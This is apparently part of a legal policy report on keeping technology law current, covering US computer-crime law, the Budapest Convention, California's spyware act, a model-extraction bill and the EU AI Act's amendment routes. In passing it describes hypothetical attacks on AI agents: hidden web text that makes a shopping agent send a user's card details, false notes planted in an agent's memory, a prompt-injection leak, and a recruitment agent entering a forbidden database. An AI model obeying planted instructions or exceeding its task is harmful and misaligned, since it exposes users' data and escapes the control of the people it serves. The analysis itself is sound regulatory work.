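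Another part of the same law fits Case 2 better. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data. A false note in an agent's memory fits this wording better than it fits the AI Act's "data poisoning", even though Congress wrote the wording in the 1990s with viruses in mind. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the applicant meant to corrupt the employer's data and wasn't just lying about a qualification.

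### A treaty updated by guidance notes

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, also defines crimes in technology-neutral terms. The about eighty countries that have joined must outlaw, among other things, access to a computer system "without right" and the damaging, deletion, alteration or suppression of data. The drafters said they chose neutral language so that the offences would also apply to future technologies.

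Amending a treaty with so many members is slow. Since 2012, the committee of member countries has instead published guidance notes. Each note states the members' common understanding of how the existing articles apply to a particular kind of attack.

| Subject of the note | Year of the note | Years after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 2013 | 12 |
| Phishing and identity theft | 2013 | 12 |
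| Attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic | 2013 | 12 |
| Spam | 2014 | 13 |
| Election interference | 2019 | 18 |
| Ransomware | 2022 | 21 |

Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The convention does not mention encryption for ransom. But breaking into the system is access without right, and making files unreadable is suppression of data, so the committee could explain the crime as a combination of offences already in the convention.

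Ransomware gives a better idea of how slow this method is than the intervals in the table do. It became a mass problem around 2013, and the note on it followed nine years later. The intervals in the table are not a fair measure because phishing and traffic attacks were already well known in 2001 and the committee began its series only in 2012. Prosecutors did not have to wait for the ransomware note, since the offences applied all along.

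A guidance note is a list that no legislature has to enact. It gives police and prosecutors named attacks to work with, and leaving an attack out does not weaken the convention's articles. But the note does not bind courts. Each country's judges apply their own criminal code, and a committee cannot fill gaps in that code. A note on prompt injection could probably deal with the leak in case 3 by the same method used for ransomware. The hidden text in case 1 would be harder to cover because the convention's fraud offence requires a loss of property, and a place on a shortlist is not property.

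The offences themselves have aged well. The cybercrime convention that the United Nations adopted in December 2024 closely follows the 2001 provisions on illegal access and interference with data.

### California's list of spyware behaviours

In 2004 California tried the opposite approach. Spyware, software that installs itself by trickery and then watches or exploits the user, was infuriating owners of home computers, and the state's Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act listed what such software must not do. Among the forbidden behaviours are:

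- deceptively changing the browser's home page or bookmarks
- deceptively recording keystrokes to collect personal information
- disabling security software
- using the consumer's modem to run up charges
- opening a series of advertisements that the user cannot close without closing the browser or turning off the computer

The items have aged at different speeds. Recording keystrokes and disabling security software are still standard criminal methods. The modem item targeted programs that secretly dialled expensive telephone numbers, and it lost most of its purpose as people gave up dial-up. Leaving it in does no harm, and the same is true of the older attacks in NIST's and OWASP's lists.

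In November 2005, ten months after the act took effect, plaintiffs in a Californian class action invoked it against Sony BMG, whose music CDs had installed copy-protection software that hid itself from the computer's owner. The company settled the litigation, so the case did not produce a ruling on whether the act's list covered a technique that few consumers had heard of when the list was written. Few later decisions have depended on the act, probably in part because it sets no damages of its own and a plaintiff has to combine it with other consumer law. The small number of decisions is therefore weak evidence that the wording failed.

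Regulators also used general law against spyware. In October 2004, within weeks of the governor's signature, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first spyware case, against a company that changed people's home pages and bombarded them with pop-ups. The FTC relied on a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It used the same wording in 2019 and 2021 against companies selling apps that let a buyer secretly monitor someone else's phone.

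AI agents expose a gap in the Californian act's definition of software. The banned behaviours all involve software, which the act defines as instructions "written in any programming language". Suppose a web page contains a hidden sentence in plain English, and a consumer's shopping agent obeys it and sends her address and card number to a stranger. She suffers the same harm as spyware victims did, but the act doesn't cover her because English is not a programming language. A longer list of behaviours would not have covered her either, as long as the definition stayed the same.

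### A federal bill on AI model extraction

Congress is considering a law against one named attack on AI, model extraction, which means copying a model using its answers. Researchers demonstrated it against commercial services in 2016. American developers now complain that Chinese competitors do it on an industrial scale. Its usual name is adversarial distillation, after the ordinary technique of training one model on another's outputs.

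The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a response to those complaints and would order the government to identify foreign attackers. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, highlights a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and the possibility of trade restrictions and sanctions. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction, and a White House memorandum on the same problem followed the next day. The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, records a 43 to 0 vote to approve it with amendments.

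Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, thinks the existing CFAA and federal trade secret law are probably not enough against coordinated, state-linked extraction. The history of "access" makes this plausible. A company that opens an account and asks a model a million questions is using access that the owner allowed. If its only wrong is to train a rival model on the answers, it closely resembles Van Buren, who misused information that he was allowed to see.

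As introduced, the bill defines model extraction as the unauthorised extracting of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where "such querying" does any one of these things:

1. It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It violates terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

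The false accounts in the second item are a familiar kind of fraud. The third item attaches federal consequences to a breach of contract, which the Supreme Court hesitated to do in 2021. Maldonado objects that contract terms differ between companies, change often and prohibit much harmless conduct. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction.

Her objection is a good one, and it applies to ageing as well as breadth. A definition that incorporates companies' terms of use never becomes outdated, because the companies can revise those terms whenever they like. Senator Warner's 2026 bill similarly referred to NIST's taxonomy "or successor publication", but NIST does not sell models. Here, the companies that gain from a wider federal definition would have the power to update it.

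Her own version would not cover a foreign laboratory that used its real name and paid its bills but copied a model. The owner would have to sue the laboratory for breach of contract, perhaps in a foreign court. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping researchers off a sanctions list.

The definition may also be too narrow. The bill's opening findings mention stolen model weights, but "such querying" describes only asking a model questions, so someone who copied the weights from a server without permission would not clearly be carrying out a model extraction attack. The CFAA, an older and more general law, covers that theft but is poorly suited to extraction through queries, which the new bill would address specifically.

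Maldonado more broadly advises regulating harmful conduct rather than the technique, since developers distil models legitimately every day. The conduct and the technique are easy to confuse. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) defines distillation itself as a process that uses false accounts, which would make the fraud part of the method. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate proposal from October that would have NIST develop guidance. That is closer to the Budapest method, and guidance is much easier to correct than a statutory definition.

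### Two rulings on how vague a security duty can be

The FTC's ban on unfair practices is the most general security duty in American law, though it was not written for security. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it considered listing the unfair methods of competition and decided against it. "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", the committee wrote, and it predicted that a complete list would need rewriting as soon as it was finished. Congress extended the ban to practices that harm consumers in 1938. Since 1994, the statute has required the agency to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

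In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times and took card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at obvious points. Wyndham replied that it had not had fair notice because no rule specified which measures it had to take.

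In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the appeals court rejected that defence. It held that Wyndham was not entitled to know precisely which measures the law required, as long as it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The statutory test compares costs and benefits, much like Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and the FTC had published a security guide in 2007 as well as complaints against other companies. The court thought Wyndham could hardly have been surprised by such a finding after the second break-in.

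The court applied wording from 1938 to a network intrusion that happened seventy years later, but it decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead. Wyndham settled a few months later. The case did not test the limits of the duty, because Wyndham's alleged failings were so basic.

An employee at LabMD, a small laboratory that tested for cancer, had installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, and it exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court refused to enforce the order. It assumed that the company's carelessness was unfair but found that the order did not prohibit any specific conduct. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert to argue about whether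 some measure was reasonable, and a judge would have to manage the company's security.

The two decisions can be reconciled because Wyndham was about the notice a company needs before a regulator may bring a claim, while LabMD was about an order that carries penalties for disobedience. On this view, a legislature can state a duty generally, but somebody has to make it specific before a court can punish a company for disobeying an order. In January 2020 the FTC announced that its data security orders had become more detailed, partly because of LabMD, and now included measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

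### Duties that later acquired measures

The FTC made a similar change to its Safeguards Rule. The rule, adopted in 2002, applies to financial businesses that banking regulators don't oversee, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. It originally required each company to have a security programme appropriate to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The company had to put someone in charge, assess foreseeable risks, design safeguards, supervise its suppliers and keep the programme up to date, but it could decide nearly everything else.

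In 2021 the agency added specific requirements. Companies must now encrypt customer information, log user activity, and require multi-factor authentication, which combines, for example, a password with a code from a device. Companies that don't monitor their systems continuously must have someone try to break in once a year and must scan for weaknesses every six months. Two of the five commissioners voted against the change, arguing that it replaced a flexible rule with a prescriptive one that would burden smaller firms. The majority did leave some flexibility. A company may replace multi-factor authentication with a control that is at least reasonably equivalent if the person in charge of security approves it in writing, and businesses with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from several requirements.

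The EU took a similar step with its directives on the security of essential services, such as energy, transport and hospitals. The first directive, from 2016, required "appropriate and proportionate" measures and gave online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services a short list of five matters to consider. NIS 2, which replaced it in 2022, kept the general duty and added ten measures that companies must take at a minimum. They range from backups and incident handling to supply chain security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. In October 2024 the Commission added a regulation that spells out the ten measures in much more detail for cloud services and certain other digital businesses.

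### Whether general duties gather lists

| General duty | Adopted | Where a list appeared | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on unfair practices | 1938 | In the FTC's orders, by 2020 | About 80 |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | 2002 | In the rule, in 2021 | 19 |
| California's duty of "reasonable" security | 2004 | In an attorney general's report, in 2016 | 12 |
| EU duty on essential services | 2016 | In the replacement directive, in 2022 | 6 |

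The table suggests a pattern, though it may not always hold. Regulators see the same failures repeatedly, list them, and eventually make the list compulsory. Companies often want this too, because with a list they know when they have done enough.

But only two of the four duties acquired a list in their own text. California's duty of reasonable security dates from the same year as its spyware act, which makes the two an unusually good comparison. The duty's core wording has stayed the same, but legislators have repeatedly lengthened the list of data it protects, adding biometric data in 2019 and genetic data in 2021. In 2016 the state's attorney general endorsed a list of twenty controls from a security organisation as a minimum, but this was an official's opinion, not an amendment. Legislators have also removed lists, such as the list of techniques in the AI Act's definition of AI.

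A handful of chosen laws also cannot establish a trend. These laws are well known because somebody litigated or amended them, while a general duty that works without dispute produces no court judgments. A proper test would take every security duty enacted in, say, 2005 and count how many had acquired a list of measures twenty years later. The American states would be a good place to try this, since many passed laws on reasonable security around that time.

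The contents of these later lists may be more useful to drafters of AI law than how often such lists appear. Article 15(5) names attacks, such as data poisoning, while the Safeguards Rule and NIS 2 mostly name precautions. Multi-factor authentication protects an account whether the thief guessed the password, bought it or tricked the owner into typing it, so the requirement stays useful when thieves change how they get passwords. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve an agent's emails to unknown addresses would help in case 3 regardless of how the attacker had influenced the agent.

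Rules that require specific precautions also rest on assumptions about who will use a system. The Safeguards Rule requires multi-factor authentication for "any individual" who accesses an information system. An AI agent that logs in to customer records overnight is not an individual. If a court followed the reasoning in the Perplexity case, the person using the agent would count as the one accessing the system, and she would have to complete multi-factor authentication even if she was asleep when the agent logged in. The rule's older, vaguer requirement of safeguards appropriate to the risk deals with that agent more sensibly.

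## Changing a list after enactment: delegated acts, reviews and amending laws

The FTC needed the votes of only three commissioners to add multi-factor authentication to its Safeguards Rule. Changing the EU AI Act normally takes a new law. The European Commission has to propose it, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have to adopt it. The Commission can change some details of the Act alone, including several lists, but not the list of attacks in Article 15(5).

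### Article 290 and "non-essential" elements

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to authorise the Commission to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law through a measure called a delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. It may also let Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block a particular act. To do either, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority.

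The treaty does not define "essential". In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must make political choices itself, including those that seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

Courts enforce the limit. EU law required energy labels to show how much energy an appliance consumes during use, but the Commission's delegated act on vacuum cleaners relied on tests with empty dust containers. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the act. In 2018, after the labels had been in shops for four years, the EU's General Court annulled it because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law.

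### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

Article 97 of the AI Act collects the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces it with the 2026 amendments.

| Part of the Act | Can a delegated act change it? |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Yes, within the eight existing areas |
| Exemptions for low-risk systems in those areas | Yes, on certain conditions |
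| Which Annex III uses need outside assessment | Yes |
| Required contents of technical documentation | Yes |
| Codes for types of AI system, used by certification bodies | Yes |
| Computing threshold for models with systemic risk | Yes |
| How Articles 9 to 15 apply to certain products | Yes, but only to limit them |
| Area headings in Annex III | No |
| Definition of AI (Article 3) | No |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | No |
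| Attacks named in Article 15(5) | No |

The Commission cannot use delegated acts to update the Act's definition of AI. Article 97 does not mention Article 3, and the definition, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has no annex for the Commission to edit. One published study of the Act's technology neutrality states that delegated acts can update the definition. That would have been roughly right about the 2021 proposal, which listed AI techniques in an annex the Commission could update.

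The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The powers last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can revoke a power at any time, but this does not affect acts already in force.

Some of the powers are also duties. Under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts on the computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, though it judges when they are necessary.

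The Commission can add AI systems to Annex III on two conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. The systems must be intended for use in one of the existing areas, and they must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Employment is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could add, for example, agents that negotiate salaries if they were risky enough. It could not easily add a general office agent that starts ranking applicants when nobody chose that purpose, because the first condition depends on the system's intended use.

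The power to require outside assessment may be more useful for the recruitment agent. Vendors of such agents currently assess their own products, but a delegated act could require an independent body to examine them before sale. A competent assessor would look at an agent's memory and permissions even though Article 15(5) mentions neither.

### Two new powers that touch Article 15

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave the Commission two powers that affect Article 15 without changing its text. Under one of them, in the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other EU product law already protects people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 do, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. This power covers products such as medical devices and toys but not recruitment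 systems, and the Commission cannot use it to add an attack to the list.

The second power concerns machinery. The Omnibus took machines such as factory robots out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, by delegated act. These requirements are due to apply by August 2028 and must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. The Commission will therefore draft a counterpart to Article 15(5) for these machines. It may copy the list of attacks unchanged, but it could probably also mention prompt injection.

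If the legislature can leave the security requirements for AI in machinery to the Commission, it is hard to argue that a list of attacks is too essential to delegate. Parliament and the Council could probably have used the Omnibus to move the list in Article 15(5) to an annex and let the Commission update it.

The Omnibus mentions agents in a new list of codes that certification bodies use to describe the kinds of AI they are competent to assess. The last code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The Commission can revise these codes by delegated act, but the attacks that an agent must withstand stay as they were in 2024.

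### Reviews under Article 112

The Act also requires the Commission to check regularly whether parts of it need changing. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets three main cycles:

- every year, the high-risk uses in Annex III and the prohibited practices in Article 5
- by August 2028 and every four years after that, the area headings in Annex III, the transparency duties and the system of supervision
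- by August 2029 and every four years after that, the whole Act

Article 15(5) falls only under the last of these, so its first scheduled review is due 20 months after vendors of recruitment systems have to comply with it. The Commission can propose an amendment earlier if it thinks one is necessary, but the schedule doesn't require it to review the article before then.

A review ends in a report, which does not itself change the law. If the Commission finds a gap in Annex III, it can follow up with a delegated act, but for a gap in Article 5 it has to propose a law, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on it.

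The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 media-reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU law. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 prohibits or might need to prohibit.

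The Commission found one potential gap. AI systems that produce sexual images of real people, or child sexual abuse material, did not fall under the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission said it would analyse the matter further, but the EU institutions had already agreed to ban such systems, and member states had confirmed the deal a week before the report appeared.

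Other suggestions went onto a list for monitoring. One member state wanted to ban AI systems intended to develop malware, but the Commission thought other laws covered these well enough. Another worried about self-help therapy chatbots, most of which match no use in Annex III. None of the annex's eight area headings mentions mental health, so even if the Commission decided these chatbots were high-risk, it might need a new law to add them.

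The Commission does not deserve all the blame for this, because the high-risk duties had not started and most member states thought it too early to change either list. Still, the incidents used in the report were almost a year old when it came out. Schrepel complains that EU digital laws provide for many reviews but seldom compel anyone to act on them, and this review fits that description.

### Wireless devices: a power that lay unused for seven years

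The Radio Equipment Directive shows what can happen when the Commission does have the power to act alone. It covers devices that communicate by radio, such as phones, baby monitors and connected toys. The 2014 directive requires these devices not to harm networks, to include safeguards for personal data and privacy, and to support features that protect against fraud, but only in the categories that the Commission chooses by delegated act. Until the Commission chose some, no manufacturer had to meet these requirements.

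| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Parliament and the Council adopt the directive |
| June 2016 | The directive starts to apply, without the dormant requirements |
| October 2021 | The Commission adopts the delegated act that activates them from August 2024 |
| February 2022 | The delegated act enters into force |
| August 2022 | The Commission requests supporting standards |
| July 2023 | The Commission postpones the duties by a year |
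| August 2024 | The European standards bodies publish the standards |
| January 2025 | The Commission cites them in the Official Journal, with restrictions |
| August 2025 | The duties apply |

In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council showed that a stranger with a phone could talk to a child through a doll called My Friend Cayla. Germany's network regulator took the doll off the market two months later, under a national law against disguised listening devices. The Commission adopted its delegated act more than four years after these warnings.

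The Commission postponed the start date because the standards bodies needed more time to finish the standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. Without those standards, many manufacturers would have had to pay for outside assessment. The Commission had set the start date in its own delegated act, so it could change the date with another delegated act.

The wording itself aged well. The requirement for "safeguards to ensure that the personal data and privacy of the user" are protected suited a smartwatch in 2021 as well as a phone in 2014. The Commission only had to name the devices, chiefly those that connect to the internet, along with toys, childcare equipment and wearables. Legislators had sensibly kept the general duty in the directive and left the choice of devices, which was more likely to change, to the Commission, but nothing required the Commission to make that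 choice.

### The Digital Omnibus: eight months from proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) began a much faster change, even though Parliament and the Council used the full legislative procedure, which is expected to be slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 26 March 2026 | The three institutions hold their first political negotiation |
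| 13 May 2026 | Member states' representatives confirm a deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts the text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products |

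Legislators passed the Omnibus quickly largely because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect six days before that date. If negotiations had run into the autumn, companies would have had to comply with duties that legislators were about to postpone.

Parliament and the Council added the new prohibitions, which the Commission had not proposed, after a public outcry in January 2026 over sexualised images that people had made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for work that national law permits, such as police investigations and compliance tests. The bans became law quickly because a suitable bill was already going through the legislative process. A gap discovered in August 2026 could not have been closed until the next suitable bill.

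Some systems will also remain exempt after the delay ends. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting Article 15. The notes the agent stores may change its behaviour considerably over the following years, but they are unlikely to count as a change in its design.

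### Where the time went

| Stage | Security of wireless devices | Ban on AI-made sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| From the original law to the first formal step | 7 years 6 months | 1 year 5 months |
| From that step to entry into force | 3 months | 8 months |
| From entry into force to application | 3 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Total | 11 years 3 months | 2 years 5 months |

The first formal step is the adoption of the delegated act in one case and the Commission's proposal in the other. Counting from these steps makes the delegated act look faster than it was, because the Commission had already held a public consultation on wireless devices in 2019.

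Even so, the delegated act shortened the formal procedure by only about five months. Most of the eleven years passed before the Commission acted or while manufacturers waited for standards, and a different procedure would not have reduced either delay.

The last stage is hard to compare directly, because a company can stop offering a "nudification" app much faster than it can redesign a baby monitor. The AI Act's high-risk duties are a better comparison for the wireless rules. The duties for recruitment systems will apply three years and four months after the Act entered into force, close to the three and a half years for wireless devices. Late standards delayed both sets of rules, by 16 months for recruitment systems and 12 months for wireless devices.

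A delegated act that added memory poisoning to a list of attacks would probably fall in between. Vendors would need time to test their products, but they would not be starting from nothing, because the duty to resist interference would already apply.

### Speed and parliamentary control

Supporters of delegated acts point to speed and expertise. The Commission's AI Office employs people to follow research on AI agents from week to week, which members of Parliament cannot do, and it can call on national experts. Parliament can still veto a delegated act.

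A veto gives Parliament less control than a vote on the text. Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, and if neither objects in time, it takes effect without a vote. Because an objection in Parliament needs a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. Yet a delegated act that adds a use to Annex III can impose expensive duties on vendors, and one that removes a use can take protection away from the people those systems are used to judge. Civil society groups, by contrast, have criticised the Act for giving the Commission no way to update the list of prohibited practices.

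Vetoes do sometimes block delegated acts. In February 2019 the Commission adopted one listing 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Council unanimously rejected it the following month because it objected to how the Commission had drawn up the list. The Commission did not adopt a new list until May 2020.

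Countries on that list had diplomats to argue for them, but the applicants who lose out in case 2 because someone planted a false note in the agent's memory have no comparable advocates. A list of attacks that required too much of vendors would therefore be more likely to draw objections than one that required too little.

An amending law does not guarantee an open debate either. According to the Council of the EU (2026), its negotiators had agreed most of the Omnibus with Parliament by 17 April, three weeks after the first political negotiation. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the Council then promised to approve Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. Members could still have amended the text in the June vote (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*,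 2026), but that would have put the whole deal at risk with the August deadline approaching.

Delegation is easier to defend for a list of attacks than for a list of prohibitions. Experts can determine whether attackers can poison an agent's memory, whereas banning a use of AI is a choice about what kind of society people want. Adding an attack to the list also involves some value judgment, because defending against it costs vendors money and someone has to decide whether the protection is worth it. But the legislature has already made most of that decision by requiring "appropriate" solutions.

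### Automatic triggers

One way to keep a power from going unused is to have an event trigger the change. The European Commission proposed a version of this in the Omnibus. According to its review, the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were sufficiently available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

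This would have given companies time to use the standards before the duties began. But they would have had at most six months' notice of the start date, and the Commission would have decided when the support it was responsible for organising was good enough. Parliament and the Council kept only the final date. Companies can plan around that date, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are not ready.

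For a list of attacks, a trigger could be the addition of a new attack to a recognised catalogue. Senator Warner's 2026 bill does something similar with NIST's taxonomy. The people who maintain the catalogue would then be making law without any veto over their work, and companies would have a strong reason to influence them. Even a change of name could cause legal trouble. If a law had been tied to NIST's headings when NIST replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement", the law would have changed at once, and vendors would have had to work out whether their duties had changed too.

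A trigger could instead depend on the number of incidents, but one based on OWASP's incident data would have missed prompt injection. The Commission also found the summaries in incident databases too brief to work out precise proportions. Vendors may be the only ones who know about an attack on their product, and they would have a reason not to report it if doing so led to a new duty.

A milder trigger would require a decision without dictating the result. When NIST or OWASP added an attack, the Commission would have six months either to add it to the legal list or to publish its reasons for leaving it out. Parliament and the Council could still object. This seems the most promising version, although the deadline would need some consequence for missing it, since the first "yearly" review took almost two years.

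### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is the most direct application of Ohm's argument for laws that go out of date.

American surveillance law gives this some support. A section of the Patriot Act that let the government demand business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress extended it several times with fairly modest changes. The expiry date mattered most in 2015, when it helped to force a reform two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

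An expiry date is riskier for a law that protects people. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks. It lapsed for about six weeks from the end of September 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget, although few people in Congress wanted it to lapse. If all of Article 15 had an expiry date, vendors who disliked it would only have to keep legislators from agreeing on a replacement.

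Legislators could avoid this by letting only the list expire and keeping the general resilience duty in force. Vendors would then lose their clearest guide to testing, and authorities would lose the part of the law that is easiest to enforce, so both would have a reason to ask for a new list. They have no such reason while the old list stays in force. Legislators might still renew the old list word for word to save time.

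The expiry date would also have to leave time to gain experience with the list. If the list in Article 15(5) had expired two years after the Act entered into force, it would have lapsed in August 2026, sixteen months before any recruitment vendor had to follow it.

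## Product-safety law: general requirements filled in by technical standards

EU law has an older way of updating technical details than delegated acts or expiry dates. The legislature enacts a short general requirement, and private standards organisations write the details in a separate document, which they can revise without a vote in Parliament. The AI Act relies on this method, so the practical meaning of Article 15 for the vendor of a recruitment agent depends heavily on a technical standard that is still a draft.

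### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to put technical details into the law itself. A 1978 directive on tractor drivers' seats, for example, included dimensions and vibration tests. Every government had to agree to each such directive, so many took years, and by then manufacturers had often changed their designs.

In May 1985 the governments adopted the New Approach. Since then, product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For instance, a 1988 directive required toys for children under three to be too large to swallow or inhale. It left the exact size to the matching standard, under which a toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside a small test cylinder.

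Harmonised standards are voluntary. A toymaker can skip the cylinder test and prove in some other way that a child cannot swallow the toy. But if it follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the toy gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Most companies want that certainty, so they treat many voluntary standards as rules.

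### Essential requirements for machines and software

Machinery law shows how long an essential requirement can last. A 1989 directive required a machine's control systems to be "safe and reliable" and to withstand normal use and external factors. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, keeps the same idea, but legislators had to add to it. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", and control systems that learn must not make a machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". In 1989 engineers mostly had heat, dust and vibration in mind, though a court might have stretched "external factors" to cover hackers.

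The rule about a machine's defined task nearly fits case 4. A recruitment agent that gets into a forbidden database has gone beyond its task, and the rule does not require an attacker. But it applies only to machinery, so it does not help the database's owner.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 uses the same method for software and connected devices. It requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, then adds thirteen more specific requirements that apply where relevant. Most of these name precautions or results instead of attacks. For example, products must limit their attack surfaces, control access, record relevant internal activity, and protect stored data against "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user".

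That last requirement fits case 2 better than anything on Article 15(5)'s list, because the employer never authorised the false note. The requirements on access and confidentiality fit the leak in case 3 reasonably well. Case 4 is a poor match because the requirements mainly protect the product and its data, and in that case the intrusion comes from the product itself.

A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

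1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.
2. The manufacturer's procedures for finding and fixing vulnerabilities meet that act's requirements too.
3. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition, the vendor still has to show that it reached the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires, so the other two conditions offer much less relief than they seem to. According to the recitals, its risk assessment should also consider AI-specific weaknesses, such as data poisoning. The vendor mainly saves paperwork, and it still has to meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

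Many recruitment vendors probably can't use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies supply as a product, along with the cloud functions that software needs. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service for managing a smart lock. The act covers an agent sold as a desktop program, but probably not the same agent if employers can reach it only through a website.

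The standards for this act are also at an early stage. The first was published on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the Commission's request, and sets out general principles for many kinds of product. More than 30 others are in preparation. The act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems take effect.

### From a request to a presumption of conformity

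Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI Act's harmonised standards. Their members are national standards bodies. EN 18286, a standard on quality management, was the first to go through the whole procedure:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for standards on particular articles. It sent its first AI request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final Act.
2. **Drafting.** Experts from the national bodies write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and cannot vote.
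3. **Public enquiry.** Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, gives the dates for EN 18286 as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.
4. **Formal Vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text. CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that this vote closed on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July.
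5. **Citation.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and the request, then cites it in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it did so for EN 18286 on 14 October.

Providers that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to conform with Article 17, which covers how they organise their work. The presumption does not extend to the security of their products.

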